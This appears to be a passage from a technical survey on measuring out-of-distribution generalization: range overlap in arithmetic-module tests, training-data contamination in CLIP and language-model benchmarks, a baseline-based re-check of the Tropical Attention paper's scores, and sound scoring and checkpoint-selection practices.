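| Madsen and Johansen, default | 1 to 2 | 2 to 6 | 0% |
| Madsen and Johansen, mixed signs | −2 to 2 | −6 to −2 and 2 to 6 | 0% |
| Schlör and colleagues | −3 to 3 | −5 to −3 and 3 to 4 | 0% |
| Heim and colleagues, addition and multiplication | −1 to 1 | −4 to 4 | 25% |
| Heim and colleagues, division | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 50% |
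| Heim and colleagues, square root | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 50% |

(The survey misprints the negative test range in the iNALU paper as −5 to −5, which would be a single number.)

Heim and colleagues' task differs from the earlier ones in more than its ranges, although they describe it as identical. In the default setup, each part covers 25% of the list and the two parts overlap by 50%, but Heim and colleagues give these defaults as 50% and 25%. Their division task also uses 1 divided by a sum, while the other two papers divide one sum by another.

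The inclusive range accounts for only part of the incomparability. Each list has 100 numbers, so the chance that every number in a test list comes from the training range is 4⁻¹⁰⁰, effectively zero. The overlap matters more for the sums the network has to handle. With the default ranges in Madsen and Johansen, a sum of 25 numbers is between 25 and 50 in training and between 50 and 150 in the test, so every test sum is new. With numbers from −1 to 1 in training and −4 to 4 in the test, positive and negative numbers largely cancel, and about 38% of the test sums fall within the interval that contains 95% of the training sums.

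A disjoint range doesn't always prevent this. In the mixed-sign test, every number is outside the training range, but if each number can be positive or negative, about 41% of the sums fall within the corresponding interval. To test unfamiliar sums, an evaluator has to check the sums themselves.

The ranges also affect the size of the errors. If a module made every sum 0.1% too small, its mean squared error on a single sum would be about 38 times as large in Madsen and Johansen's default test as in the inclusive one.

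Overlap can also vary within one experiment. In a smaller task, Heim and colleagues trained networks on two numbers from 0.1 to 2 to predict their sum, product and quotient, and the square root of the first number. They tested the sum, product and quotient on a regular grid where both numbers ran from about −4 to 4, and about 6% of the points had both numbers within the training range. For the square root, the first number ran from 0.1 to 4 on a regular grid, and half of its values were within the training range. The square-root test is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than the other three, although its errors appear in the same table.

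With some distributions, the training and test ranges always overlap. An exponential distribution can produce any positive number, so changing its average makes some numbers more common without introducing any new ones. Schlör and colleagues acknowledge that their test with this distribution is not extrapolation in the literal sense. They cut off the tails of normal distributions, which have the same problem, so that the test range could lie outside the training range.

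### Are disjoint ranges enough?

A follow-up paper, *Improving the Robustness of Neural Multiplication Units with Reversible Stochasticity* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2022), used nine pairs of training and test ranges that did not overlap, such as training on 1 to 2 and testing on 2 to 6, or training on 10 to 20 and testing on 20 to 40. The task was only to multiply two numbers.

For the first of these pairs, an ordinary network with 100 hidden units had a mean squared error of 0.0000003 inside the training range and 37 outside it. The neural multiplication unit, introduced by Madsen and Johansen, had almost no error in either range. But it was unreliable when the training numbers were between −2 and −1, so an evaluator who tested only the first pair would have wrongly concluded that it had learned to multiply. None of the existing modules succeeded on all nine pairs.

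The module has a weight *w* for each input *x* and multiplies the factors *wx* + 1 − *w*. A weight of 1 includes the input, and a weight of 0 ignores it. For the inputs −2 and −1.8, weights of 1 give the correct product, 3.6. But weights of −1/6 and −1/2 give factors of 1.5 and 2.4, whose product is also 3.6. This solution works for that pair of numbers but not in general, and it can draw the weights away from the correct values during training. A test therefore needs several training ranges to show how far a success depends on the numbers used in training.

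A disjoint range can also begin at the edge of the training range. One of the nine pairs has training numbers from 1.1 to 1.2 and test numbers from 1.2 to 6. A test value of 1.21 is new, but it's a much easier test of extrapolation than 5.9. Reporting scores for separate bands of test values would show the difference.

### When is an inclusive range useful?

People usually give a model a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If a test has the same mixture, its overall score is a good estimate of how well the model will work for them. A score on unfamiliar inputs alone would be too low an estimate.

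Inclusive ranges also produce lists that mix familiar and new numbers, which a disjoint range leaves out. At *c* = 3, about 96% of lists of eight are mixed, while 3.9% contain only new numbers. A disjoint test contains only lists of the second kind. If the training range is −1 to 1, it would leave out a list such as 0.5, −0.2 and 2.7, and a model might have trouble combining numbers of such different sizes.

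The evaluator can keep a test range that includes the training range and report the familiar and new cases separately. With generated lists, this only requires counting the new numbers in each list and reporting the score for each count. Readers can then calculate the average for whatever mixture they expect.

*SurfaceBench* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tests methods that look for the formula behind a three-dimensional surface. The methods receive points whose coordinates lie between −5 and 5. The OOD test uses only coordinates from −10 to −5 and from 5 to 10, so a good fit in the training range cannot improve the OOD score. On a surface with two input coordinates, a test covering −10 to 10 would have had 25% of its points in the training region.

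Methods that did well inside the training range often did much worse outside it. A formula can have a small fault that becomes visible only at larger values. For instance, an unwanted term of 0.001*x*⁴ adds about 0.6 at *x* = 5 but 10 at *x* = 10. The greatest distance between the surfaces tended to grow more than the average distance, which suggests that the formulas often failed badly in particular places instead of becoming less accurate everywhere.

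Even with this design, if both coordinates have to come from the outer bands, the test points all lie in the four corners of the larger square, which make up 25% of its area. No test points fall in another 50% of the area, where only one coordinate is outside the training range.

Goel, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *PDEInvBench*, divide the range into three parts. Their models look at a simulation of a physical system, such as a moving fluid, and estimate a constant behind it, such as the fluid's viscosity. The constant is the model's output, so this is a shift in the output range. For the systems that change over time, the researchers report three scores:

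- The in-distribution test uses new constants from the parts of the range that training covers.
- The "non-extreme" OOD test uses the middle 16% of the range, which they leave out of training.
- The "extreme" OOD test uses the smallest and largest 10%, which they also leave out.

Because the withheld middle values lie between the smallest and largest training values, an evaluator can't measure overlap from the endpoints alone.

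An average score would also hide some effects. Simulations from more starting conditions clearly reduced the error on the first two tests for every system, but reduced it only modestly on the extreme values. For one system, a model of two reacting chemicals, the relative error on the extreme values was close to 100%, about the same as for a model that always answers zero. Adjusting the trained model to each new simulation, by checking its estimate against the known physical equations, helped most at the extremes in that system but made almost no difference for the two fluid systems.

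### What if the training range is unknown?

All of these calculations require the evaluator to know what the model trained on. This is often impossible for a model trained on a large part of the web, and a test that was OOD for earlier models may no longer be. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match images with text. Its training data came from the web, which contains many sketches and paintings, so these kinds of images may not be OOD for it. This could explain why CLIP recognizes objects in them much better than earlier models trained mostly on photographs, a result that many researchers took as evidence of OOD generalization.

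An earlier study had removed images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, point out that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were still sketches, paintings or similar pictures, which they call renditions. A model doesn't need to have seen a particular sketch of a dog to benefit from having seen millions of other sketches. They tested this as follows:

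1. They started with LAION, a public collection of web images with captions, and used a version with about 200 million images after the removal of near-duplicates.
2. They labelled 19,000 of these images as natural (mostly photographs), renditions or ambiguous.
3. They trained classifiers on the labels and set them to be right at least 98% of the time when they assigned an image to either of the first two groups. This yielded 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.
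4. They used the same classifiers to remove images of the wrong kind from the standard test sets.
5. They trained one CLIP model from scratch on the natural images and another on a random sample of the same size from the whole collection.

They also trained models on mixtures. The table gives the average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural images | Renditions |
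|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the whole collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on the random sample, although they were slightly more accurate on natural images. The ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. Adding only renditions to the first training set was enough to restore the lost accuracy. This check is important because the classifiers had also removed many ambiguous images from that set, which could have caused the loss.

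The remaining 17.8% is far above random guessing, so the model did learn something about renditions from natural images. That score may still slightly overestimate OOD performance, since a classifier with 98% precision could have let about a million unsuitable images into the training set. The test sets had a similar problem before the researchers cleaned them. On the uncleaned sets, the model trained on natural images scored 22.0% on renditions, partly because some of the images labeled as renditions were photographs. These models are also small by the standards of late 2026.

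Test problems for language models can also overlap with the training data. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo, an open language model, for problems with the same content as test problems but different wording. It found such duplicates for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test and for all of those in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. A search for matching text would miss them.

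Training on these duplicates also raised accuracy on other problems from the same benchmark, by up to 22 percentage points in controlled experiments and 10 to 11 points at realistic rates of duplication. Most of the gain did not carry over to similar benchmarks. Holding out part of a benchmark therefore does not ensure that a high score reflects a general skill.

Hidden overlap can also make a model look worse than it is. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of scanned documents in sixteen categories. Some researchers had used receipts and business cards to test whether classifiers become less confident when a document belongs to none of the categories. But the "budget" category already contained receipts, and "resume" contained business cards. When a classifier confidently labelled a receipt as "budget", as it had been trained to do, the test counted this as a mistake.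 The collection's creators had not published category definitions, so the researchers could not have known about the overlap.

If some of the training data is public, an evaluator can at least estimate the overlap. *OODBench* (2026) does this for models that process images and text, and concludes with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models have an overlap of no more than 5% with its OOD images. A 5% overlap inflates accuracy only slightly. If a model scored 40% overall and solved every familiar case, its accuracy on the new cases would still be about 37%. However, the estimate depends on how a match is defined, and the LAION experiment shows that training images can help a great deal without matching any particular test image.

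Another option is to invent a task. Zhao and colleagues tried their letter-string problems on existing language models, which answered at random. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on some of the problems, so the training set for the task was known. The fine-tuned models showed weaknesses similar to those of the models trained from scratch. However, random answers don't prove that every part of a task is new. One of the operations, shifting each letter by 13 places, is a well-known cipher that appears on many websites.

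The evaluator has to train the model from scratch to have full control. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses simple, machine-written children's stories that should contain almost no spelling mistakes. The model reads one character at a time, and the test adds typos that don't change the length of any word. Typos are new to the model, the input stays the same length, and the evaluator can make the shift larger by misspelling more words.

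## What does a check of one published protocol show?

*Tropical Attention*, by Hashemi and colleagues, reports separate tests for longer lists and larger values on eleven tasks and gives the range of numbers for each task. A reader can therefore work out what the correct answers look like in each test without running a model. In several tasks, the answers change so much between training and test that the scores are hard to interpret.

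### How tropical attention works

Tropical attention takes a maximum in place of ordinary attention's weighted average, in which an important item's share tends to shrink as the list grows. For item *i*, it calculates

$$c_i=\max_j\{v_j-d(q_i,k_j)\},\qquad d(q,k)=\max_t(q_t-k_t)-\min_t(q_t-k_t)$$

Here *v*_j is the content of item *j*. The model computes two short lists of numbers, *q*_i from item *i* and *k*_j from item *j*, and the distance *d* between them is small when they match. If *q* is (3, 5, 4) and *k* is (1, 3, 2), all three differences are 2, so *d* = 0. If *k* is (1, 4, 2), the differences are 2, 1 and 2, so *d* = 1. An item with content 7 and distance 0 beats an item with content 9 and distance 3, and adding a hundred items that each come to less than 7 would not change the result.

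The design imitates dynamic programming, which solves a problem by repeatedly adding up costs or values and keeping the best option. Hashemi and colleagues prove that tropical attention can carry out *T* steps of such a procedure on *N* quantities, using *T* layers with *N* attention heads (parallel attention units) in each. The models in their experiments have one layer and two heads, so the proof doesn't guarantee that these models can represent the procedures in the tests. Hashemi and colleagues argue in their conference slides that a shallow network can be enough.

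### The tests and their ranges

The experiments compare three Transformers: one with tropical attention, one with standard attention, and one with "adaptive" attention, an earlier attempt to keep the attention weights concentrated on longer inputs. All three have the same width and the same number of layers and heads. For each task, the researchers train each model from scratch on 100,000 examples of 8 elements each.

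The length test uses 64 elements, or 16 for the two graph tasks. The value test keeps 8 elements and changes the range of the numbers:

| Task | What the model must find | Numbers in training | Numbers in the value test | Goal number in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset sum | Whether some of the numbers add up to the goal | −5 to 5 | −20 to 20 | 1 to 10 |
| Three-sum | Whether three of the numbers add up to the goal | −20 to 20 | −375 to 375 | −75 to 75 |
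| Coin change | Fewest coins that make the goal | 1 to 10 | 11 to 21 | 10 to 20 |
| Bin packing | Number of bins of a given capacity that the items fill | 1 to 10 | 11 to 100 | 10 to 30 |
| Knapsack (two versions) | Highest value within a capacity | 1 to 10 | 11 to 21 | 10 to 20 |
| Balanced partition | Smallest difference between the sums of two groups | 1 to 10 | 11 to 100 | None |
| Quickselect | Positions of the *k*-th smallest number | 1 to 10 | 11 to 21 | None |
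| Convex hull | Points on the outer boundary of a set | 0 to 10 | 11 to 21 | None |
| Floyd–Warshall | Shortest distance between every pair of nodes | 1 to 15 | 16 to 30 | None |
| Connected components | Pairs of nodes with a path between them | Connection probability 0.001 | Connection probability 0.1 | None |

Most of the test value ranges do not overlap the training ranges. Only subset sum and three-sum use test ranges that include the training range, and in both tasks very few lists of eight numbers fall entirely within it.

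The connection probability of 0.001 in the last row may be a misprint. Eight nodes have 56 possible directed connections, so at that probability about 95% of the training graphs would have no connections at all (0.999⁵⁶). If the entry is correct, the models had almost no examples of a path between two nodes to learn from.

The perturbation test, which the researchers call an adversarial attack, changes each number with probability 0.5, using a random integer. For subset sum, this integer is between 10 and 30, while the original numbers are between −5 and 5. Nearly every perturbed list therefore contains numbers outside the training range, so the test is partly a value test. The perturbations are also random, whereas an adversary would choose the most damaging ones.

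### Did the goal numbers move too?

The table of ranges has a column for the values in the OOD test but none for the targets. According to the appendix text, however, the OOD tests for subset sum and coin change broaden both the value range and the target range, and those for bin packing use larger items and larger capacities. For three-sum, the text mentions only the values.

If the goals did move, the value test changed two properties for some tasks and only one for others. Hashemi and colleagues' slides describe the tasks but give no ranges. They have published their code, and anyone who wants to reproduce the scores should check the ranges there and which version of the paper the code matches.

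For bin packing, the bin capacities probably did change. If they had stayed between 10 and 30 while item sizes rose to between 11 and 100, about 89% of the items would not have fit into an empty bin. The correct answer would then have depended on whether the program gave each oversized item its own bin or left it out.

The knapsack tasks have a similar gap. The appendix text for the standard version mentions larger values and larger weights, but the table gives no OOD range for weights. If only the values rise, a model can still choose several items. If the weights also rise to between 11 and 21 while the capacity stays between 10 and 20, no two items fit together, and the task becomes finding the most valuable single item that fits.

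We made the following calculations ourselves. We use the training goals unless otherwise stated, and assume that the generator draws whole numbers independently and uniformly, including both endpoints. We also assume that the reported errors are in the original units, such as squared numbers of coins. The scores come from the paper's first version, from May 2025. In the conference slides, coin change and bin packing are classification tasks, so squared errors no longer apply to them.

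### Coin change

In the value test, the smallest coin is 11. Two coins are worth at least 22 and the goals range from 10 to 20, so a goal can only be made with one coin of exactly that value. The dataset gives the answer 0 when no combination works, so every correct answer is 0 or 1.

No coin matches a goal of 10. For each of the other ten goals, the chance that none of the eight coins matches is (10/11)⁸, or about 47%. The share of problems with the answer 1 is then

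$$P(\text{answer}=1)=\frac{10}{11}\left[1-\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{8}\right]\approx 0.485$$

A model that always answered 0.5 would miss by exactly 0.5 each time, for a mean squared error of 0.25. The standard and adaptive Transformers did much worse than this, with errors of 1.06 and 0.67, and the tropical Transformer did slightly better, with an error of 0.21.

This check holds whether or not the model may use a coin more than once, because two coins overshoot the target either way. The conference slides limit each coin to one use, and the preprint leaves this open.

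Raising the coin values also lowered the correct answers. Most training problems need two or more coins. One coin is enough only when the goal is 10 and the list contains a 10, which happens in about 5% of training problems. A model that always answered 2 in the value test would have an error of about 2.5, and even the standard Transformer did better than that. We can't tell how much of the Transformer's error came from unfamiliar coin values and how much from giving answers that were normal in training.

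If the goals also rose, for instance to between 22 and 42, answers of 2 or more would be possible again. An error of 0.21 might then be a good result, but the test would no longer isolate the effect of larger values.

The length test has no such ambiguity, since it keeps the training ranges. With 64 coins and only ten possible values, nearly every list contains all ten. A goal of 10 then needs one coin, and every goal from 11 to 20 needs two. A model that always gave the most common training answer, 2, would be wrong for one goal in eleven.

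Balanced partition has the same weakness. A list of 64 numbers from 1 to 10 can almost always be split into two groups whose sums are equal or differ by 1. The answer is then 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd, and each happens half the time.

| Test | Correct answers | Constant guess | Error of the guess | Standard | Adaptive | Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin change, larger values | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
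| Coin change, longer lists | Nearly always 1 or 2 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Balanced partition, longer lists | Nearly always 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 13.48 | 4.19 | 0.25 |

On longer lists of coins, all three models did worse than the constant guess. On balanced partition, the tropical model's error equals that of a constant guess of 0.5. To do better, the model would have to determine whether the total is odd. This is a form of parity, the problem that Altabaa and colleagues' small Transformers could not fit even on their training data.

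The tropical model's output may well have stayed near 0.5 as the lists grew, while the outputs of the other two models drifted. Stable output is an advantage, but an error of 0.25 on this test is no evidence that the model can partition a list.

### Bin packing

The number of bins is roughly the total size of the items divided by the capacity. Eight items with sizes from 1 to 10 total 44 on average, and 64 items total 352. Averaged over capacities from 10 to 30, these totals fill 2.4 and 19.5 bins. Rounding up to whole bins brings the averages to about 3 and 20 (or 19 if the generator leaves out the upper endpoints).

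Eight items never need more than 8 bins, so no training answer is above 8. In the length test, the average answer ranges from about 12 at a capacity of 30 to more than 35 at a capacity of 10. Even at a capacity of 30, an answer of 8 or less would require a total item size of at most 240, almost five standard deviations below the average. The length test therefore also tests an entirely new output range.

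The reported errors are 136.5 for the standard model, 129.8 for the adaptive one and 95.4 for the tropical one. Their square roots show that the models typically missed by 10 to 12 bins. A few constant answers help to put these errors in context:

| Constant answer | Approximate mean squared error at length 64 |
|---|---|
| 3 (average training answer) | 340 |
| 8 (highest possible training answer) | 195 |
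| 20 (average test answer) | 50 |

A model whose output never went above 8 would have an error of at least about 195, because every correct answer is above 8. All three models had lower errors, so they must have produced outputs beyond the training range on at least some lists, though they did not extrapolate nearly far enough.

The errors cannot show whether the models had trouble with 64 items or with answers as high as 20. Another test could use 64 very small items to keep the answers familiar, since 64 items of size 1 need only 3 to 7 bins. These lists would also be unusual because nearly all their items would have the same size. But if a model did well on them and badly on ordinary lists of 64, its errors would more likely come from the high answers than from the number of items.

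### Three-sum and subset sum

Eight numbers can form 56 groups of three. In training, each group's sum lies between −60 and 60, so it matches a random goal from −75 to 75 with probability 1/151. The share of problems whose answer is yes is therefore at most 56/151, or about 37%. The actual share is lower, because different groups often have the same sum.

With 64 numbers there are 41,664 groups of three. Their sums cover every value from −60 to 60 except a few near the ends. Most "no" answers come from goals outside that range, which make up 20% of goals. About 77% of the answers are "yes".

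The value test has the opposite effect. With numbers from −375 to 375, the sums spread over a much wider range, so each group matches an unchanged goal with a probability of about 0.001, and at most 5.6% of the answers are yes.

Hashemi and colleagues report micro-F1, which can be calculated over both answers, making it equal to accuracy, or over the yes answers only. The second method seems more likely, because the standard Transformer scored 0% on Quickselect with larger values, and an accuracy of 0% would mean that it labelled every position wrongly. With the second method, a model that always answers yes has an F1 of 2*b*/(1 + *b*), where *b* is the base rate.

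| Three-sum test | Base rate | F1 of always answering yes | Standard | Adaptive | Tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer lists | About 77% | About 87% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Larger values, goals unchanged | At most 5.6% | At most 11% | 28% | 30% | 25% |

All three models score high on longer lists, but still below a model that always answers yes. Their scores on larger values are low, but more than twice that model's. These low scores may therefore be the better evidence that the models use the input.

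If the scores are instead accuracies, the models did slightly better on longer lists than always answering yes. On larger values, they did far worse than always answering no, which would be right at least 94% of the time. Readers need both the base rate and the exact definition of the score to choose between these interpretations.

The base rate is even more extreme for subset sum. With 64 numbers from −5 to 5, practically any goal from 1 to 10 is the sum of some subset, so nearly every correct answer in the length test is "yes". A program that always printed "yes" would score close to 100%. The standard Transformer scored 18%, the adaptive one 30% and the tropical one 80%.

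When the correct answer is always yes, F1 depends only on how often a model answers yes. Based on their F1 scores, the tropical model answered yes on about two-thirds of the lists and the standard model on about a tenth. This is one of the largest gaps in the paper's results, but it doesn't show that the tropical model can find subsets, because the test contains almost no lists where the correct answer is no.

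An evaluator can't easily fix this by balancing the "yes" and "no" answers. The positive numbers in such a list add up to about 87 on average, so in a typical list every positive goal below that is reachable. Goals of 90 or 100 would produce more "no" answers but would also be far above the training maximum of 10. Specially built lists, such as even numbers with an odd goal, would keep the goals within the training range, though a model could learn that pattern too.

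### What the comparison still supports

All three models were run on the same tests, so their ranking is informative even where the individual scores are hard to interpret. The tropical model had the best score on all eleven length tests and on eight of the eleven value tests. If the three models were equally good and the tasks independent, a given model would have a 1 in 3¹¹ (1 in 177,147) chance of coming first in all eleven length tests. The tasks are not fully independent, and the results tables do not include the spread across training runs, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern.

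The paper's two results tables give no in-distribution scores to compare with the OOD scores, so it is harder to tell whether any of the models "generalizes" by the paper's own standard.

Some length results hold up well under the same kind of check. In the convex-hull task, about a sixth of 64 evenly scattered points lie on the boundary, so a model that marked every point would have an F1 of about 29%. The tropical model scored 95%, compared with 49% for the adaptive model and 45% for the standard one. If the score is accuracy instead, marking no points would give about 83%, which is still below the tropical model's 95%.

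The tropical model's result on Quickselect is also fairly strong. Because the numbers repeat, the *k*-th smallest value occupies about 7 of the 64 positions on average, and marking every position would give an F1 of about 20%. The tropical model scored 68%, the adaptive one 17% and the standard one 3%. The researchers also plotted the attention for lists of up to 1,024 numbers. Tropical attention stayed concentrated on a few items, while the other two kinds spread out as the lists grew. This fits their explanation that taking a maximum works better on longer lists than taking a weighted average.

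The convex-hull task also isolates a change in value range. Its coordinates run from 0 to 10 in training and from 11 to 21 in the test, so the whole set of points moves by 11 along each axis. The shapes, distances and correct labels keep the same distribution. Yet the tropical model scored 34%, and the other two scored 21%. With 8 points, about two-thirds lie on the boundary, and marking every point would score close to 80%. All three models therefore failed this test, and neither a change in the task nor a change in the distribution of correct labels can explain the failure.

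## How should results be scored and models selected?

Several scores in the tropical-attention tests were hard to interpret because the correct answers changed along with the inputs. When that happens, most of the common scores can rise or fall from one test to the next even if the model is no better or worse at the task.

### Errors that grow with the numbers

Suppose a model's answers are always 10% too low. Its squared error is 16 when the correct answer is 40, and 1,600 when the correct answer is 400. If every correct answer grows tenfold, the mean squared error becomes 100 times as large, although the relative error is still 10%.

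Dividing each error by the correct answer gives 10% in both cases. But this relative error exaggerates small errors when the correct answer is near zero, as sums of positive and negative numbers often are. An error of 0.1 is 0.25% of 40 but 1,000% of 0.01. For such tasks, dividing by a typical size for the whole test, such as the standard deviation of its correct answers, is safer.

Division has a similar problem even when the model's weights are correct. Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, set the weights of several modules to their correct values and found that the test error grew as the divisors approached zero. One of the modules adds a tiny constant to its inputs. If that constant were 0.00001, the module would output about 990 instead of 1,000 for 1 ÷ 0.001, a squared error of about 98. With a divisor of 1, the same constant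 would cause a squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰.

### Long answers

As the length tests showed, the share of perfect answers falls as answers get longer, even when the error rate per digit stays the same. At 99% accuracy per digit, 92% of 8-digit answers are perfect (0.99⁸), compared with 53% of 64-digit answers (0.99⁶⁴). Evaluators should therefore also report the share of correct digits.

Accuracy averaged over every position in a sequence can also overstate how well a network handles longer inputs. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained small networks to read numbers from 0 to 4 and, after each one, output the running total's remainder when divided by 5. Training sequences had up to 40 numbers, and one test used sequences of 80. The first 40 answers in that test are no harder than those in training, so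 a network that was perfect up to position 40 and guessed afterwards would get about 60% of the answers right. Goo and colleagues score only the last position, where the same network would get 20%.

Some evaluators also give the model the correct earlier part of the answer when they score each element, as *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) does in its length tests. This measures each step separately, but in ordinary use a model has to build on its own output, so one wrong carry can spoil every later digit.

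### Yes/no questions

Take a model that answers yes to 80% of the questions whose correct answer is yes and to 10% of the others. Its scores depend on the base rate:

| Base rate | Accuracy | F1 for the yes answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.5% | 43% | 85% |
| 50% | 85% | 84% | 85% |
| 95% | 80.5% | 89% | 85% |

As the base rate rises, F1 more than doubles and accuracy falls, while balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, stays the same. The base rates in the three-sum tests were almost this far apart.

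Evaluators can also generate as many questions with the answer yes as with the answer no, but this changes the lists, as the earlier goal-number example showed. Using balanced accuracy doesn't require changing the lists, but it does require enough questions of each kind. At a base rate of 5%, a test of 1,000 questions has only about 50 with the answer yes, and the accuracy on those has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

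### What would a guess score?

A baseline shows what a model could score without solving the task. For numerical answers, the simplest baseline gives the same number *g* every time. If the correct answers *y* have the average ȳ, its mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE}(g)=\text{Var}(y)+(\bar y-g)^2$$

In the earlier adding task, the training lists had 8 numbers from 0 to 10 and an average sum of 40. Lists of 16 such numbers have sums that average 80, with a standard deviation of 11.5. Always answering with the training average gives a root-mean-square error of about 42 on the longer lists, while always answering 80 gives 11.5. A model with an error of 20 has learned to give larger answers for longer lists, but it is still less accurate than always answering 80. Nobody could choose 80 without seeing the test answers, so this baseline is a check on whether the model can tell one test list from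 another, not a rival model.

For multiple-choice answers, an evaluator can rescale accuracy so that random guessing scores 0. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) does this for sequences of twice the training length. The usual formula is (*A* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *A* is the accuracy and *c* is the accuracy of guessing. An accuracy of 60% then becomes 0.2 with two possible answers and 0.5 with five.

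Judging consistency also requires baselines. One of Goo and colleagues' designs averaged 19.4% accuracy at length 80, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 points across three random seeds, but guessing would score 20%. The researchers warn against reading a small spread near chance as success.

### The success criterion of Madsen and Johansen

A baseline marks the bottom of the scale. For exact arithmetic, Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, proposed a way to mark the top. Researchers had been comparing the neural arithmetic logic unit with other models by the mean squared error of a single training run. From that number alone, readers could not tell whether the unit had found the right rule, or how often training would find it again. The criterion works as follows:

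1. Write down weights that solve the task exactly. To add the first two of four numbers, they are 1, 1, 0 and 0.
2. Make each weight slightly wrong, by 0.00001. The example becomes 0.99999, 0.99999, 0.00001 and 0.00001.
3. Calculate the mean squared error of this nearly perfect solution on a million examples from the test range. This error is the threshold.
4. Train the model from one random seed. The run passes if its test error is below the threshold.
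5. Repeat this with many seeds and report the share that pass, with a confidence interval.

For the interval, they use Wilson's formula. If a share *p* of *n* runs pass, the 95% interval, with *z* = 1.96, is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The simpler textbook interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), has zero width when every run fails. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 0% to 4% when all 100 of 100 runs fail.

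The part of the unit that handles multiplication passed with 31 of 100 seeds (an interval of 23% to 41%). The complete unit, which must also learn whether to add or multiply, never passed. Averaging the error over all runs would have hidden the 31 successes.

The threshold depends on the size of the numbers. *The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, 2025) lists thresholds for multiplication from about 0.000000004, for training numbers between 0.1 and 0.2, to about 0.2, for training numbers between −20 and −10. The same tiny change in the weights therefore produces errors that differ by a factor of nearly 50 million. A single fixed threshold would be much stricter for some of these ranges than for others.

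Later work on arithmetic modules adopted the criterion, sometimes with changes. In Madsen and Johansen's 2020 tests, their neural multiplication unit passed with 94 of 100 seeds on a small task, compared with 26 for the complete older unit. Mistry and colleagues used 25 seeds and a fixed threshold of 0.00001. A fixed threshold is more reasonable for division, because the ratio of two numbers from the same range is usually not far from 1, whether the numbers are large or small.

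Curry ran 25 seeds for each combination of four operations and nine ranges, and all 900 runs passed. For any one combination, 25 passes out of 25 give a confidence interval of 87% to 100% for the success rate. But Curry had fixed part of the solution in advance, so the module only had to learn whether to work with the numbers themselves or with their logarithms. When it also had to learn the rest of the solution, it succeeded much less often.

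### When is pass or fail a poor summary?

The criterion suits arithmetic modules because their solutions tend to be either almost exact or clearly wrong. Other models often fall in between, and the choice of pass mark can then decide the result. Goo and colleagues compared a standard network with one that had an extra attention component, using seven seeds for each. At length 80, the average accuracies were close, at 69.2% and 70.8%. The standard network's runs ranged from 33% to 87%, however, and the other network's only from 62% to 80%. Counting the runs above two possible pass marks gives opposite winners:

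| Pass mark | Standard network | With extra attention |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| 80% | 4 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Scoring runs as pass or fail can also add noise. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to find a red ball in a small grid world, with 30 seeds for each of two designs, and re-evaluated every saved model three times. A run counted as having "acquired" the task if its success rate was at least 75% at two consecutive evaluations. Random variation in the evaluations, rather than real differences between runs, accounted for 76% of the variation in this pass/fail score. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between the designs would take about 100 seeds with the pass/fail score but only about 10 with the final success rate.

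Each of those evaluations had only 32 episodes, so if the true success rate were 75%, the measured rate would have a standard error of almost 8 percentage points. Madsen and Johansen test each run on 10,000 examples, which should make this sampling noise much smaller.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A training run usually produces many checkpoints, and the evaluator has to decide which one to test. Most evaluators choose the one with the best score on in-distribution validation data. If every checkpoint scores close to 100% on that data, the scores are of very little use for predicting performance on other data.

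*The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that in-distribution validation scores can be a poor guide to OOD accuracy. One of its experiments used COGS, a dataset in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas and are tested on new combinations and deeper structures. The original COGS study stopped training once the in-distribution validation score stopped improving, and reported an OOD accuracy of 35%. Running the same code without early stopping raised the accuracy to 65%, and other changes to the training set-up raised it to 81%. The paper also compared three ways of scaling the model's internal representations of words and positions. All three reached 100% on the validation data, but their OOD accuracies were 62%, 78% and 80%.

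An evaluator could instead pick the checkpoint with the best score on the OOD test. The test data would then influence the choice of model, so the score would no longer measure performance on an unfamiliar shift. Choosing this way can also inflate the score substantially. If the scores of 20 checkpoints vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best will be about 19 points above that average.

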